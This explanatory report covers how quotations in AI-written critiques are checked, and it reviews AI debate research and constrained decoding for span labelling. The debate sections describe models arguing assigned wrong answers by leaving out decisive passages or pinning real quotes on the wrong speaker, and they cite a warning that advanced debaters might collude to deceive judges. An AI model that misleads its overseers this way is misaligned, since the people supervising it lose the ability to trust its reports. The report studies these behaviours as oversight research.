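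Longer quotations make this worse. If the critic had also quoted the line after A, the matched passage would have had 53 characters, and the quotation would have scored 98.1% despite the same missing "=". At a 95% threshold, any passage of 80 characters or more can lose the word "not" and the space after it and still pass. Raising the threshold for long quotations catches more of these errors, but then a single dropped comma may make a whole paragraph fail.

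Very short quotations have the opposite problem. Below 20 characters, a 95% threshold permits no edits, so fuzzy matching adds nothing to exact matching. Lowering the threshold to 80% would accept `x = 7` as a quotation of `x = 1`. Even an exact match proves little for a tiny quotation. The string `amount` occurs nine times in the program, two of them inside `amounts`, and a critic that had never seen the program could have guessed it. A minimum length helps, as does requiring the match to begin and end at word boundaries.

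One possible remedy is to give different edits different weights, which the Helsinki notes call a weighted edit distance. If changing an operator had a weight of 10 and swapping one kind of quotation mark for another had a weight of 0.1, A would score 52.4% and B 99.4%. This works for symbols and digits but not for words, since turning "not" into "now" changes an ordinary letter. A checker would need a separate list of words such as "not", "no" and "never" that must match exactly.

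Code allows a more reliable test, because a program can parse it. Python's own parser produces the same structure for B and for the real line, since the kind of quotation mark doesn't change what the line does. For A it produces a different comparison operator. (The checker must first add a body to the `if`, because the line is not a complete statement.) Comparing parsed code would accept B and reject A without a threshold. It would not help with a critique of layout or style, which parsing discards.

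Fuzzy matching is therefore better at finding the passage a quotation came from than at deciding whether to accept the quotation. Once the checker has found the closest passage, it can list the edits and accept the quotation only if every edit is of a kind known to be harmless. Semin and colleagues likewise warn that using fuzzy matching to handle copying errors may introduce new ones.

### A quotation that occurs twice

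Quotation C passes exact matching, but `return None` appears in both functions. If the interface shows the first occurrence, the reader sees the comment beside `withdraw`, which makes a single withdrawal. The comment is about earlier withdrawals, so it looks false there, and the reader may dismiss a real bug.

People who annotate web pages have the same difficulty, and the W3C has a standard way of dealing with it. Its Web Annotation Data Model includes a text quote selector, which records the quoted words together with a little of the text on either side. For C, it would look like this:

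```json
{
  "type": "TextQuoteSelector",
  "exact": "return None",
  "prefix": "if balance is None:\n            ",
  "suffix": "\n    return balance"
}
```

The characters `\n` stand for a line break. Only the second `return None` has this text around it, so the selector identifies one place. A four-space prefix would not have been enough, because both occurrences have at least four spaces before them.

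If the context still fits several places, the standard treats all of them as selected. Sanderson (2015) proposed this rule in *Clarify TextQuoteSelector without prefix/suffix*, and suggested a longer prefix or suffix for anyone who needs a single match. In a critique, highlighting both copies of `return None` would be acceptable because a reader can soon work out which one the comment refers to, but highlighting all nine copies of `amount` would be useless.

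In a web annotation, the user selects some words and the software copies the context from the page. A critic has to write the context itself, so it has more chances to make a mistake. A checker could search for the exact words first and use the context only to choose between matches. A small mistake in the prefix would then not matter, as long as one match fitted the context clearly better than the others.

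Another solution is to narrow the search before looking for the quotation. The W3C standard lets one selector refine another, for example by choosing a paragraph and then a phrase within it. *Fix: provide tolerance for apply_patch tool* describes a similar approach for code in OpenAI's patch format, which uses no line numbers and lets a model name the class and function that contain a repeated piece of code. For C, the critic would only have to write `withdraw_all` and `return None`. This is probably the best choice for code because function names are short and usually distinctive. Prose often has no equivalent, although section headings sometimes work.

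The critic can also give an occurrence number, such as "the second `return None`". This takes very little text, but Semin and colleagues point out that it relies on the model's ability to count, which is weak. The checker and the critic must also start counting from the same number. Suppose the text occurs twice, and the checker counts from zero while the critic counts from one. If the critic writes 1 for the first occurrence, the checker will select the second without reporting an error. If the critic writes 2 for the second, the checker will find no such occurrence and can report an error.

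Once the checker has found the right place, it can also store the position. W3C calls positions "very brittle" because any edit to the text may shift them. This doesn't matter while a rater reviews a fixed answer, but if a programmer has started to fix the code, the software can use the quotation and its context to find the passage again.

### After a failed match

When a quotation fails, the system can delete the comment, show it with a warning, repair the quotation, or ask the critic to try again.

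Deleting takes the least work and guarantees that readers never see a quotation that failed the check. It works well for D, but under an exact match it also deletes B, and nobody learns that a true criticism has gone. In the *TenetBench* study, deleting every quotation that wasn't verbatim would have removed about five altered quotations for each one that was missing from the answer. The study didn't establish how many of the altered quotations accompanied true findings, so we don't know how many true findings would have been lost.

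The loss would also be uneven, because models tend to correct typos as they copy. W3C illustrates its text quote selector with a user who marks "anotation" on a web page and comments that it should be "annotation". A critic that made the same comment but quoted "annotation" would be right about the error but fail the check, because it had corrected the typo in its quotation.

Showing the comment with a warning keeps the true criticisms but takes more of the reader's time. A bare label such as "quotation not found" makes B look as suspicious as D, and may lead readers to trust the unlabelled comments too much. The debate experiments in the next section tested labels of this kind on judges. A critique would be more helpful if it showed the closest real passage beside the quotation, with the difference highlighted. The reader would see `>` next to `>=` in A and could reject that comment at once,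 but would see that only the quotation marks differ in B and move on.

Repairing means replacing the quotation with the closest passage. It works for B, where the reader gets the correct line and a true comment. For A, it puts the accurate quotation `if balance >= amount:` beside a complaint that the code refuses equal amounts. A hurried reader might miss the contradiction and believe the comment because the quotation is verified. The repair also removes the best evidence that the critic misread the code. A system that repairs quotations should therefore keep the original wording and tell the reader about the change. It also needs a minimum similarity, because even D has a closest passage.

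Before repairing a quotation, the system should check whether the criticism would still hold if the critic had quoted the real text. This is true of B but not of A. String comparison can't settle this, so a person or another model has to judge it, but the question is much narrower than whether the whole comment is true.

Asking the critic again gives it a chance to correct its mistake. OpenAI's guide to its editing tool, *Apply Patch*, recommends this when an edit fails. The developer's program returns a failed status with a clear message, and the model can read the file again or try a simpler change. For a critique, the message should distinguish a quotation that the checker couldn't find, which the critic needs to recopy, from one that it found in several places, which needs more context.

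Each retry requires another call to the model, and the critic may fix the quotation without reconsidering the comment. After a retry, A could come back with `>=` and the same complaint. D could come back attached to a real line that has nothing to do with card numbers, and this misattached comment would be harder to catch than the fabricated quotation because it would pass every string test. The request should therefore instruct the critic to decide whether the criticism still applies before supplying a new quotation, and allow it to withdraw the comment. One or two attempts are probably enough, since with many attempts the critic is more likely to find some real line that passes the check.

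The right choice depends partly on who will use the critique. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a comment whose quotation fails the check has a 30% chance of being a true criticism, that a true criticism saves an hour of work, and that checking a comment takes five minutes. On average, keeping the comment saves 18 minutes of work for five minutes of checking, so deleting it would be a mistake. If the true criticisms were mostly about style and saved ten minutes each, keeping it would save only three minutes on average, less than the time needed to check it.

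If a human rater will read the critique, it is sensible to ask the critic once more and then show any quotation that still fails beside the closest passage. If a program will act on the comments without a person reading them, it is safer to delete those that still fail. Developers who use the critiques as training data should record the original failure before repairing or retrying anything, because otherwise a critic that quotes carelessly will get the same reward as one that quotes accurately.

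## Debate experiments: showing judges which quotations are verified

Much of the evidence on how readers respond to labelled quotations comes from research on debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people checking them. Two models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a human or model judge decides which answer is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, hoping that a false argument would be hard to defend against an equally capable opponent.

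Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested the idea with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters had the full story, typically about 7,000 tokens long, but the judge couldn't see it and so depended heavily on quotations. If debaters could invent quotations freely, the one defending the wrong answer could make up a story in which that answer was correct.

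### Debate and consultancy

Each question had two answers, the correct one and a tempting wrong one. In a debate, two copies of the same model each defended one answer over three rounds, writing at most 150 words per round. Both wrote at the same time, so neither saw the other's argument until the next round.

The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which a single model defends one answer and the judge questions it. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer to defend about half the time, and the judge didn't know which answer was correct. Consultants could write 300 words per round, so both formats had the same limit of 900 words.

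The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer. In the "question only" condition, they saw the question and the two answers but no arguments.

| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The human results for debate and consultancy come from 21 people, who made 953 judgements on 47 questions. A model judge with access to the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between a model without the story and one with all of it.

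### How the checker labelled quotations

The debaters' instructions asked them to put a pair of tags around every quotation. A program then processed each tagged quotation as follows:

1. Convert the quotation and the story to lower case and strip the punctuation from both.
2. Search the story for the quotation as one continuous string.
3. Replace the debater's tags with tags that mean "verified" if the search succeeds, or "unverified" if it fails.

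For example, "We've been tripping for centuries" becomes `weve been tripping for centuries` in both texts, and passes. This is a normalised match. Stripping punctuation does less harm in fiction than in code. A quotation with one wrong word fails. So does one that a debater has shortened with three dots, because the words on either side of the gap are not next to each other in the story.

The program checked only tagged quotations. Untagged ones stayed in the transcript in ordinary quotation marks, and the judge was instructed to treat them as unverified. Without that instruction, a debater could have avoided the check by leaving out the tags.

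Human judges saw verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow, while model judges saw the tags. The debaters also saw the labels on earlier rounds, so they could point out an opponent's unverified quotations. They were warned in their instructions that unverified quotations would count against them.

The labels even influenced which arguments reached the judge. In the main experiments, the debating model wrote 16 versions of each argument, the program labelled the quotations in all of them, and a stand-in judge chose the most persuasive version. The stand-in was also told not to trust unverified quotations, so a version that relied on them was less likely to win. CriticGPT's selection formula had no safeguard against unverified quotations.

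More successful debaters tended to use more verified quotations. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest debater, had a notably low share of unverified quotations, and Khan and colleagues think this probably helped it win.

### How judges used the labels

In a survey partway through the project, 13 of the 16 human judges who replied (81%) said they mostly relied on quotations to decide. People don't always know what persuaded them, but an experiment with model judges also suggests that quotations matter most. The researchers compared debates and consultancies in which the models could use only quotations, only arguments, or both. Judges did best with quotations alone. They did worst with arguments alone, because a model defending the wrong answer could lie more easily.

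Adding arguments to the quotations therefore made judges less accurate. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because people find a transcript with them more natural to read. Jain and colleagues saw something similar in their fact-checking study when they added the AI's reasoning and verdicts to the quotations.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because removing the quotations also removed the judge's only direct view of the story. Another test comes closer by changing only the labels. The researchers took transcripts of debates on 150 questions and relabeled one side's quotations from verified to unverified. If the judge used the labels, it should have trusted that side less.

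With the original instructions, the model judge's accuracy barely changed, so it accepted "unverified" quotations as readily as verified ones. The researchers then explained the labels more explicitly and told the judge to consider them while reasoning. The judge's accuracy was then high when the wrong side's quotations had the unverified label and low when the correct side's did.

The second result shows that the instructions worked, but also how much damage a faulty checker could do. The judge discounted genuine quotations because of their new labels. If an honest debater miscopied one harmless word, the judge would presumably discount that quotation too. A strict matching rule is therefore riskier when the reader cannot look up the passage.

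### True quotations that mislead

Human judges chose the wrong answer in 161 of the 953 judgements, with error rates of 22% in consultancies and 12% in debates. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts, the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories to find out why. A mistake could have several causes, so the percentages in this selection from their results don't add up to 100.

| What contributed to the mistake | Wrong consultancies | Wrong debates |
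|---|---|---|
| The judge couldn't draw key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer | 74% | Not applicable |
| The model defending the correct answer chose its quotations poorly | 13% | 67% |
| Quotations could not easily show that the correct answer was right | 5% | 26% |
| The judge misread the transcript or missed key evidence | 11% | 25% |
| The model defending the correct answer used unverified quotations | 3% | 0% |

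Misquotation hardly appears in the table, and the larger problem was which genuine quotations the judge saw. The last row covers only the correct side, and the researchers had no separate category for judges who believed an invented quotation. The closest category is "too trusting", for judges who agreed with a wrong consultant despite having no plausible evidence. It applied to 14% of the wrong consultancies.

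One question was why nobody in a town knew a man called Haron Gorka. He was a visitor from another star system, but the consultant had to argue that he was using a false name. The consultant quoted a post office worker and other locals who had never heard of him, but left out the line "We've been tripping for centuries, visiting every habitable star system", which would have settled the question. When the judge asked whether Gorka could be an interstellar visitor, the consultant answered that the text did not suggest the townspeople were aware of one. The judge chose the false-name answer with 55% confidence.

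In another consultancy, the consultant defended the correct answer about how an organisation prevented crime. The rival answer involved brain implants, so the judge asked for evidence about them, and the consultant replied that the story never mentioned any. A judge who can't read the story can't tell this honest reply from a dishonest one. A quotation checker doesn't help, because the reply contains no quotation to check.

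Questions work better when the wrong answer depends on something specific being in the text. One consultant had to argue that a senator "chewed out" a character named Conners. When the judge asked for a passage showing this, the consultant could offer only inferences, and the judge correctly rejected its answer with 85% confidence.

People quote selectively too. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) used people as consultants, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the judges' errors in that study arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the related concern that the way a debater presents evidence can affect how the judge interprets it, even if all of it is true.

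### Quoting the rest

In a debate, the opponent can quote what the first debater left out. The debaters' instructions encouraged this by offering credit for showing that an opponent's quotation was misleading.

One debate was about a hike that a boy named Eddie took with his neighbour Teena. The wrong answer was that he spent the hike teaching her about isotopes, and the debater defending it quoted Eddie's explanation of how scientists make them. The opponent pointed out that this conversation took place over dinner, after the hike, and quoted the request from Teena's mother that had prompted it. The judge chose the correct answer with 85% confidence. The first quotation was real but came from the wrong occasion, much like the quotation in a misattached comment, and the checker could not detect this mismatch.

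Khan and colleagues found broader evidence that having an opponent matters. Selecting more persuasive arguments for debaters made model judges more accurate. Doing the same for consultants, who argue without an opponent, made judges less accurate because the consultants improved most at defending wrong answers.

But the opponent has to find the right passage, and poor choices of quotation by the correct side contributed to two-thirds of the wrong debate judgements. Often the story contained a line that would have proved the answer or refuted the other side, but the debater didn't use it. Some debaters repeated quotations from earlier rounds instead of adding new ones. These models were from 2023, and current ones may well be better at finding the right passage.

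A debate about a story shows how a label can make this worse. In the story, Paul and the narrator are visitors to Earth who tell each other why they have come. Paul is looking for meat, and the narrator is "Scouting the place for thrill tourists". The debater defending the wrong answer quoted the narrator's words accurately but attributed them to Paul. Its opponent objected, then kept repeating Paul's own line without showing who was speaking. The judge leaned towards the wrong answer with 55% confidence, citing as a reason that the statement was "already fully highlighted as a quote".

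The green highlighting meant only that the words were in the story, but the judge took it as evidence of who had said them. A slightly longer quotation could have prevented the mistake. Paul's answer comes right after the narrator's question, "What're you doing here on Earth?" and the words "I asked him", so quoting the question and answer together would have shown that the narrator was not the one looking for meat.

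In 26% of the wrong debate judgements, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it required a large inference from the text. The method also relies on the debaters remaining opponents, because if they cooperated, neither would quote the missing passage. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which measured how debate performs as the gap between judge and debaters grows, warns that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

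### Later debate studies

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of check in a larger study at Google DeepMind, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Model judges answered questions from nine datasets. For three of the datasets, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. A program searched the article for each tagged passage and labelled it verified or unverified, and the judge was instructed not to trust unverified passages.

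The researchers changed one word in the instructions, asking for a "passage" instead of a "quote". Models asked for quotes had tended to look for lines of dialogue. They often ignored useful narration and found nothing in articles without characters. A critic asked to "quote" a program or report could misunderstand the request in a similar way.

On these three datasets, debate beat consultancy, and for all but the weakest judge it also beat letting the judge answer without the article. The other datasets had no hidden article, so Kenton and colleagues dropped the check. Debate still beat consultancy on those datasets, but it did little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. They suspect that the high accuracy on the story questions came more from the verified quotations than from the arguments. They also doubt that people supervising very capable AI systems will usually have such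 a check, since much of what those systems know may not be in text that a program can search.

An opponent's correction is also useless if the judge can't follow it. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 mistakes that their strongest judge made on logic puzzles, where there was nothing to quote. Eleven came from the judge's own faulty logic, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument.

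*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate and consultancy on claims about COVID-19 instead of fiction. Debaters and consultants received reference sources and had to cite them. Human judges answered before and after the discussion. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after).

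The average for consultancy obscures how often consultants misled judges who started with the right answer. In the 140 sessions where a consultant argued for the wrong answer to such a judge, only 49.3% of judges still had the right answer at the end, so having to cite sources didn't stop a one-sided case from misleading people. Two AI raters found that debaters presented conflicting evidence on about 67% of claims, compared with 43% to 56% for consultants, which fits the idea that an opponent brings out what a lone adviser omits.

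*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without a hidden source. Claude Opus 4.5 used its own knowledge to debate little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, so a checker like the one for the story debates would have had no text to search. Human judges still improved, from 41.3% to 57.6%, and again consultancy didn't help. The starting figure is low because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a mistaken belief, so these percentages can't be compared with those from the story experiments.

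Khan and colleagues had expected useful forms of debate to depend on verifiable evidence. The newer result suggests that debate can help people without it, at least when the debaters are models whose developers trained them to be truthful. Debate helped model judges less reliably. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance.

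### When the reader has the source text

A debate judge can't get the quoted evidence any other way, but someone rating a critique usually has the source text and mainly uses a quotation to find the passage and read it for themselves. The gains in the story experiments therefore probably overstate what verified labels would add to a critique. When Kenton and colleagues gave judges the article itself, the judges did better than with any kind of debate, and the researchers concluded that "information is best used directly, even by a weak model".

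A blanket rule against unverified quotations also makes less sense for a rater, who can compare a failed quotation with the closest real passage and see whether it was invented or miscopied. A debate judge can't check this, so distrusting the quotation is reasonable.

In one respect, though, an ordinary critique resembles consultancy more than debate, because one model makes the case and nobody answers it. In the first program in this report, a critic quoted `return total / len(values)` and complained that the line would crash on an empty list. The quotation was exact, but the critic had left out the two lines above it:

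```python
    if not values:
        return None
```

An opponent could refute the comment just by quoting those lines. A rater can find them just as easily in a program this short, but in a larger one the line that refutes a comment may be hundreds of lines away or in another file.

Someone can also have the text without having read it. The creators of the story dataset gave some readers only 45 seconds with a story before asking them questions about it. Khan and colleagues used only questions that more than half of these hurried readers got wrong and that everyone with unlimited time got right. A rater who looks only at the highlighted lines of a long program is in much the same position as the hurried readers.

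Some newer debate research is closer to this situation. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees the problem, a proposed answer, and a critic's argument, so it checks a visible answer instead of reconstructing a hidden text. A critique tool could add an opponent, as in these experiments, by asking a second model to quote whatever in the source text counts against each comment. The rater would then see both quotations, and a program could check them in the same way.

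## Making the model copy: span labelling and constrained decoding

The checks described so far test a quotation after the model has written it. Constrained decoding works earlier, while the model is writing. At each step, a program blocks every possible next token that would make the quotation differ from the source text. This can rule out fabricated and altered quotations.

Most of the evidence comes from span labelling, in which a model marks stretches of a text and gives each one a category. A critic does much the same when it quotes a line, but it comments in its own words instead of choosing a category.

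Semin and colleagues compared the main ways of labelling spans on four tasks. The models had to find:

- names of people, organisations and places in 7,523 texts in 13 languages
- grammatical mistakes in 504 essays by learners of English
- mistakes in 867 machine translations from English
- word patterns in 1,000 random sequences of English words, where a pattern could occur several times but only some occurrences counted

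The grammar and translation tasks are closest to a critique, because in both the model looks for faults in someone else's text. The researchers ran four open models (anyone can download their weights) with five random seeds each and averaged the scores.

### Tags, positions and quotations

Suppose a model has to mark the typo in "The cat sat on teh mat". It can do so in three ways:

| Method | What the model writes | Typical failure |
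|---|---|---|
| Tagging | `The cat sat on <error>teh</error> mat` | It changes other words while rewriting the text |
| Indexing | `15:18` | It miscounts the characters |
| Matching | `teh` | It writes `the`, or the quoted words occur twice |

Critics that quote a text rely on string matching to place their comments. If the model quotes `the` but the sentence contains only `The`, as its first word, an exact search finds nothing. A search that ignores capitals finds that first word and puts the comment there.

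The methods also differ in cost. For a text of n characters with m marked spans of average length l, Semin and colleagues estimate the length of the answer in characters as

tagging: n + 28m

indexing: 17m

matching: 13 + m(29 + l)

The constants come from their tags and data formats. For a program of 20,000 characters and five quotations of 40 characters each, the tagged answer would take 20,140 characters, and the other two would take 85 and 358. Tagging is therefore an inefficient way to make a few comments on a long text.

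The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R). A span that partly overlaps the correct one earns partial credit only if its category is right. These are the scores out of 100 for Qwen3-8B, the smallest of the four models, with its reasoning mode off. LogitMatch, the researchers' own method, forces each quotation to be an exact copy.

| Method | Names | Grammar | Translation | Patterns |
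|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | 73.3 | 27.2 | 10.2 | 40.2 |
| Indexing | 19.1 | 10.4 | 7.5 | 34.1 |
| Indexing, with position numbers added to the text | 33.7 | 11.0 | 7.5 | 45.4 |
| Matching | 74.1 | 12.1 | 11.4 | 42.8 |
| Matching, with an occurrence number | 73.0 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 70.1 |
| LogitMatch | 73.3 | 17.4 | 11.2 | 40.1 |
| LogitMatch, with an occurrence number | 72.4 | 21.3 | 11.8 | 68.6 |

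Indexing did badly because models can't see character positions and have to guess them. In one Czech translation, the model gave a range that started and ended in the middle of words. Putting position numbers into the text helped a great deal in some cases, raising Llama 3.3 70B's score on names from 27.7 to 70.0. Semin and colleagues suspect that the numbers also make the text harder for a model to understand. Line numbers in code should cause less trouble, since there is only one per line and models have seen many numbered listings. A tool that asks a critic for line numbers, as OpenAI's code reviewer does, should at least print them beside the code.

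Reasoning before answering also raised Qwen3-8B's indexing score on names, from 19.1 to 69.8, partly because the model numbered the characters one by one in its reasoning. Sometimes it was still counting when it reached its limit of 16,384 tokens, so it never gave an answer.

Matching has the opposite weakness, since the model can identify the span to mark but doesn't always copy it faithfully. Llama 3.3 closed up the spaces in "Saint - Gaudens" on the names task, where the texts follow an older software convention of putting spaces around punctuation. Semin and colleagues cite earlier work in which models also corrected factual errors in sentences they were supposed to copy. For a critic this is worse than a lost space, because the correction may remove the error that the comment is about.

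Repeated words are the other difficulty with matching. On the pattern task, the researchers report that asking for an occurrence number ("the second one") improved scores by about 30 to 50 points. Llama 3.3's score rose from 48.5 to 86.5. These sequences had only about 100 words, though, and counting the copies of `return None` in a long file would be harder for a critic. On names and translations, where most spans occur only once, the occurrence number made no clear difference.

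Tagging avoids the problem because the tag marks the right occurrence. That probably explains much of its lead on the grammar task, where an essay contained about 14 mistakes averaging four characters each. A search for a word as short as "a" or "in" will often find the wrong occurrence.

The grammar task also included missing words, which leave nothing to quote. For matching, the researchers told the models to quote the word just before the gap, and a program then moved the mark to the end of that word. A critic that reports a missing check in a program could do the same if the reader knows the convention. Otherwise the quoted line looks like the faulty one.

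No method did well on translations. Gemma 4, the strongest of the four models on most tasks, scored 14.2 with tagging, or 32.5 when the scoring ignored whether it had called an error minor or major. Better copying can't fix this, because the models mostly disagreed with the human annotators about which words were wrong and how serious the errors were.

### How LogitMatch forces a copy

LogitMatch works on matching. The model writes its answer in JSON, with each quotation in a field named `text`, and a program controls which tokens it may use there:

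1. **Default mode.** The model writes freely until it opens a `text` field.
2. **Select mode.** The program blocks every token that doesn't occur in the source text. The model chooses one of the remaining tokens to start the quotation.
3. **Copy mode.** The model may write only the next token of the source text or a closing quotation mark. This step repeats until the model closes the quotation.
4. The program returns to default mode, and the model writes the category or anything else that follows.

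The program never chooses the passage. It only removes options, and the model picks from what is left according to its usual scores.

In quotation A from the bank-account critique, the critic dropped the `=` from `if balance >= amount:`. Under LogitMatch, the quotation might start with `if`, which occurs three times in the program. The published pseudocode follows a single position in the source, so a working version needs a rule for this case. It could keep all three positions open and drop those that no longer fit. After `balance`, two remain, and after `>`, only the correct line does. The critic then can't skip the `=` and go on to `amount`.

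The model could still end the quotation early, after `if balance >`. Those characters occur in the program, so the copy is exact, but the missing `=` again makes the false criticism look true. For code, it would be safer to let a quotation end only where a complete symbol ends, or to require whole lines.

Tokens complicate constrained decoding because the same text can be divided in several ways. The input may contain "Hello." as the two tokens "Hello" and ".", while the model starts its copy with "Hel" and continues with "lo". If the program allowed only the next input token, it would block a correct copy, so it has to allow every token that matches the beginning of the remaining text. Quotation marks cause a similar problem, because a single token can contain the opening mark and the first word, or the last letters, the closing mark and a comma. The program has to split such tokens and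 check the part that belongs to the quotation.

LogitMatch improved the grammar scores most. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 12.1 to 17.4, and that of Mistral Small (24 billion parameters) from 15.5 to 23.0. Semin and colleagues also report an improvement on names, but their detailed results are mixed. Gemma 4's score on names rose slightly, from 88.2 to 89.8 with occurrence numbers, while the other three models' scores fell by up to about three points. Scores for translations barely changed, and those for patterns mostly fell a little.

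A guarantee of exact copying might lower a score because ordinary matching may drop a quotation it can't find in the text, while LogitMatch turns it into a real span. That span counts as a mistake if it is the wrong one. The researchers didn't test this explanation. *Span Labeling with Decoder-Only Large Language Models* (2026), a Charles University thesis that tests LogitMatch and other methods on seven models, calls the change in F1 "negligible" and describes the method's guarantees as "decoupled from accuracy".

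The method also needs access to the model's scores at every step. Semin and colleagues could not use it with GPT-5-mini because OpenAI doesn't provide those scores. Anyone who builds a critic on such a model has to check its quotations afterwards or rely on a feature from the provider.

### Constrained tagging

Semin and colleagues also tried to constrain tagging, but gave up because tokens that straddle a tag and the text beside it caused problems. Štulc and Drchal (2026) solved these problems in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*. The model rewrites the whole text and inserts tags, while a program tracks its position in the original. At each step, the model may copy any token that matches the text that comes next, or open or close a tag where one is allowed. It can't end its answer until it has copied everything.

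The cursor also distinguishes between repeated words. If the model tags the second `return None`, the program can identify it as the second because the cursor moved past the first when the model copied it, so the model doesn't have to count and no search is needed.

The program compares bytes, the units in which a computer stores text, instead of whole tokens, so a tag can begin or end between any two characters. This was useful for translations, where 22% of the errors began or ended inside a word, typically at a wrong grammatical ending. Because the tags start with `<`, the program has to treat any `<` in the original text as text and can't let a tag open there. Only 2 of about 19,200 correct spans in the experiments started with that character, but such spans would be more common in a critique of a web page's code.

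Some models reason at length before they answer. Constraining the reasoning would make it useless, so the program starts constraining the output only when the answer begins. LogitMatch does the same.

Štulc and Drchal tested six open models on six datasets, including the names, grammar and translation data from the earlier study. Of 255,312 constrained answers, 56 (0.022%) failed to reproduce the input. In those 56, the model either never finished its reasoning or ran out of tokens partway through the copy, and none contained a copying error.

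Most of the failures came from long inputs. Ten came from the 252,930 answers in which the model handled one text at a time. The other 46 came from the 2,382 answers in which the researchers had joined up to 64 sentences into one input, so about 1.9% of those answers failed. A critic that reviews long documents will probably fail at closer to that rate, and its developers need a way to handle answers that stop halfway.

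Without the constraint, the same instructions produced a wrong copy in 34.6% of answers. That figure is high partly because the models had to reproduce entire texts and a single changed character counted as a failure. In a third method, which is closer to what critics do, the model listed each span with a snippet of surrounding words, usually four to eight, and a program searched for the snippet. The program couldn't find 8.5% of the snippets, or 22.4% on a set of legal passages, which were longer than most of the other texts. Some of the missing snippets probably differed from the original only in harmless ways.

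The constraint raised some scores substantially. On the learners' essays, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters went from 36.3 to 50.7. But Štulc and Drchal gave no credit to unconstrained answers that differed from the input. Semin and colleagues got 52.9 from the same model on the same essays without any constraint, using a program that looked for each tagged passage near its expected position and otherwise took the nearest match. The instructions also differed, so the two-point gap means little, but approximate matching afterwards worked about as well as the constraint.

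The models produced 19.5 tokens per second with the constraint and 19.4 without, so the constraint itself didn't slow them down. Tagging uses extra tokens because the model has to write out the text again. On the legal passages, with reasoning off, tagging took 3.6 times as many tokens as listing spans with snippets. On the essays, which had many mistakes, the list was longer than the tagged text. Constrained tagging would therefore suit a proofreader better than a critic that makes three comments on a large program.

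Once every span was a real passage, the remaining errors were in the choice of passage and category. On four of the six datasets, constrained tagging was less accurate on average than the list with snippets. As the model copies the text, it passes every word it could mark, and it tends to mark too many. Constrained tagging missed the fewest correct spans of the methods compared but added more wrong ones. On translations, 64.2% of the passages it marked overlapped no error identified by the annotators, compared with 59.0% for the list. Some of these may be real errors that the annotators missed, but exact copying is not evidence that they are. Štulc and Drchal warn that anyone who assumes exactly copied spans are also correctly labelled would trust wrong labels.

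### A real quotation for an invented problem

Comment D in the bank-account critique, which complains about card numbers, quoted an invented line, `log.write(card_number)`. Under LogitMatch, the critic couldn't write that line because the source text contains no token for `log`. Select mode doesn't allow an empty quotation either, so the critic would have to quote something else, perhaps `return balance`. As with a careless retry, this would replace a fabricated quotation with a misattached comment, which no string test can catch.

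This is an inference. Neither study had models write criticisms, and a model forced to quote a real line might drop the false complaint instead.

The legal passages offer some indirect evidence that using the constraint to prevent copying errors is riskier when the right response is often to mark nothing. The model had to mark the answer to a question, but half the passages contained no answer, much as a program under review may contain no bug. On average, there were 0.54 correct spans per question. With the same instructions, models marked 0.42 spans without the constraint and 1.13 with it, and the share that overlapped no correct answer rose from 41.6% to 66.9%, so most of the extra spans were wrong. On names in English news reports, the constraint also added many spans, but the share of spurious ones stayed at about 15%. The comparison isn't a clean test, because an unconstrained answer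 with any copying error contributed no spans at all.

The order of the answer probably matters too. If the critic writes its comment first, the comment is already about the card numbers when the constraint takes effect. If it quotes first, as CriticGPT does, it can still choose a criticism that fits the quoted line. But a critic that has quoted a harmless line may then produce some complaint about it. A developer should therefore give the critic a way to withdraw after quoting, such as a "no problem here" option, and an explicit way to report something missing without quoting anything.

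The constraint also hides which token the model would have chosen without it, though a developer could record this at each step. A blocked hyphen in "Saint-Gaudens" is harmless. But if the model strongly preferred `log` and the program blocked it, the critic was probably about to cite code that doesn't exist, and the comment should carry a warning. Neither study recorded blocked choices for this purpose. A simpler alternative is to let the critic quote freely, check each quotation, and apply the constraint only when a quotation fails but closely resembles a real passage. B, with its changed quotation marks, would then get an exact copy, while D would visibly fail the check. A would also get an exact copy, with the same risk as any other repair.

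### Pointers instead of copies

Software can copy a quotation from the source so that the model doesn't have to write it. Anthropic's Citations feature, introduced in 2025, does this for developers who use Claude to answer questions about documents. The software divides each document into sentences, Claude's answer points to the sentences it relies on, and the software copies their text from the document. Developers can also divide a document themselves, so a code reviewer could make each line or function a separate unit.

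Span labelling is a form of indexing in which software marks out the units in advance, so the model doesn't have to count characters. It guarantees that the displayed words appear in the source. As with line numbers, though, a wrong pointer isn't flagged. A pointer to a whole sentence is also less precise than a quotation when the criticism concerns one word.

### Training models to quote

Developers can also train a model to quote well. GopherCite, which Jacob Menick and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2022, answered questions and quoted a web page as evidence. The researchers trained it on people's preferences between answers. Constrained decoding kept its quotations verbatim, so the model had to learn which passage to quote but not how to copy it exactly.

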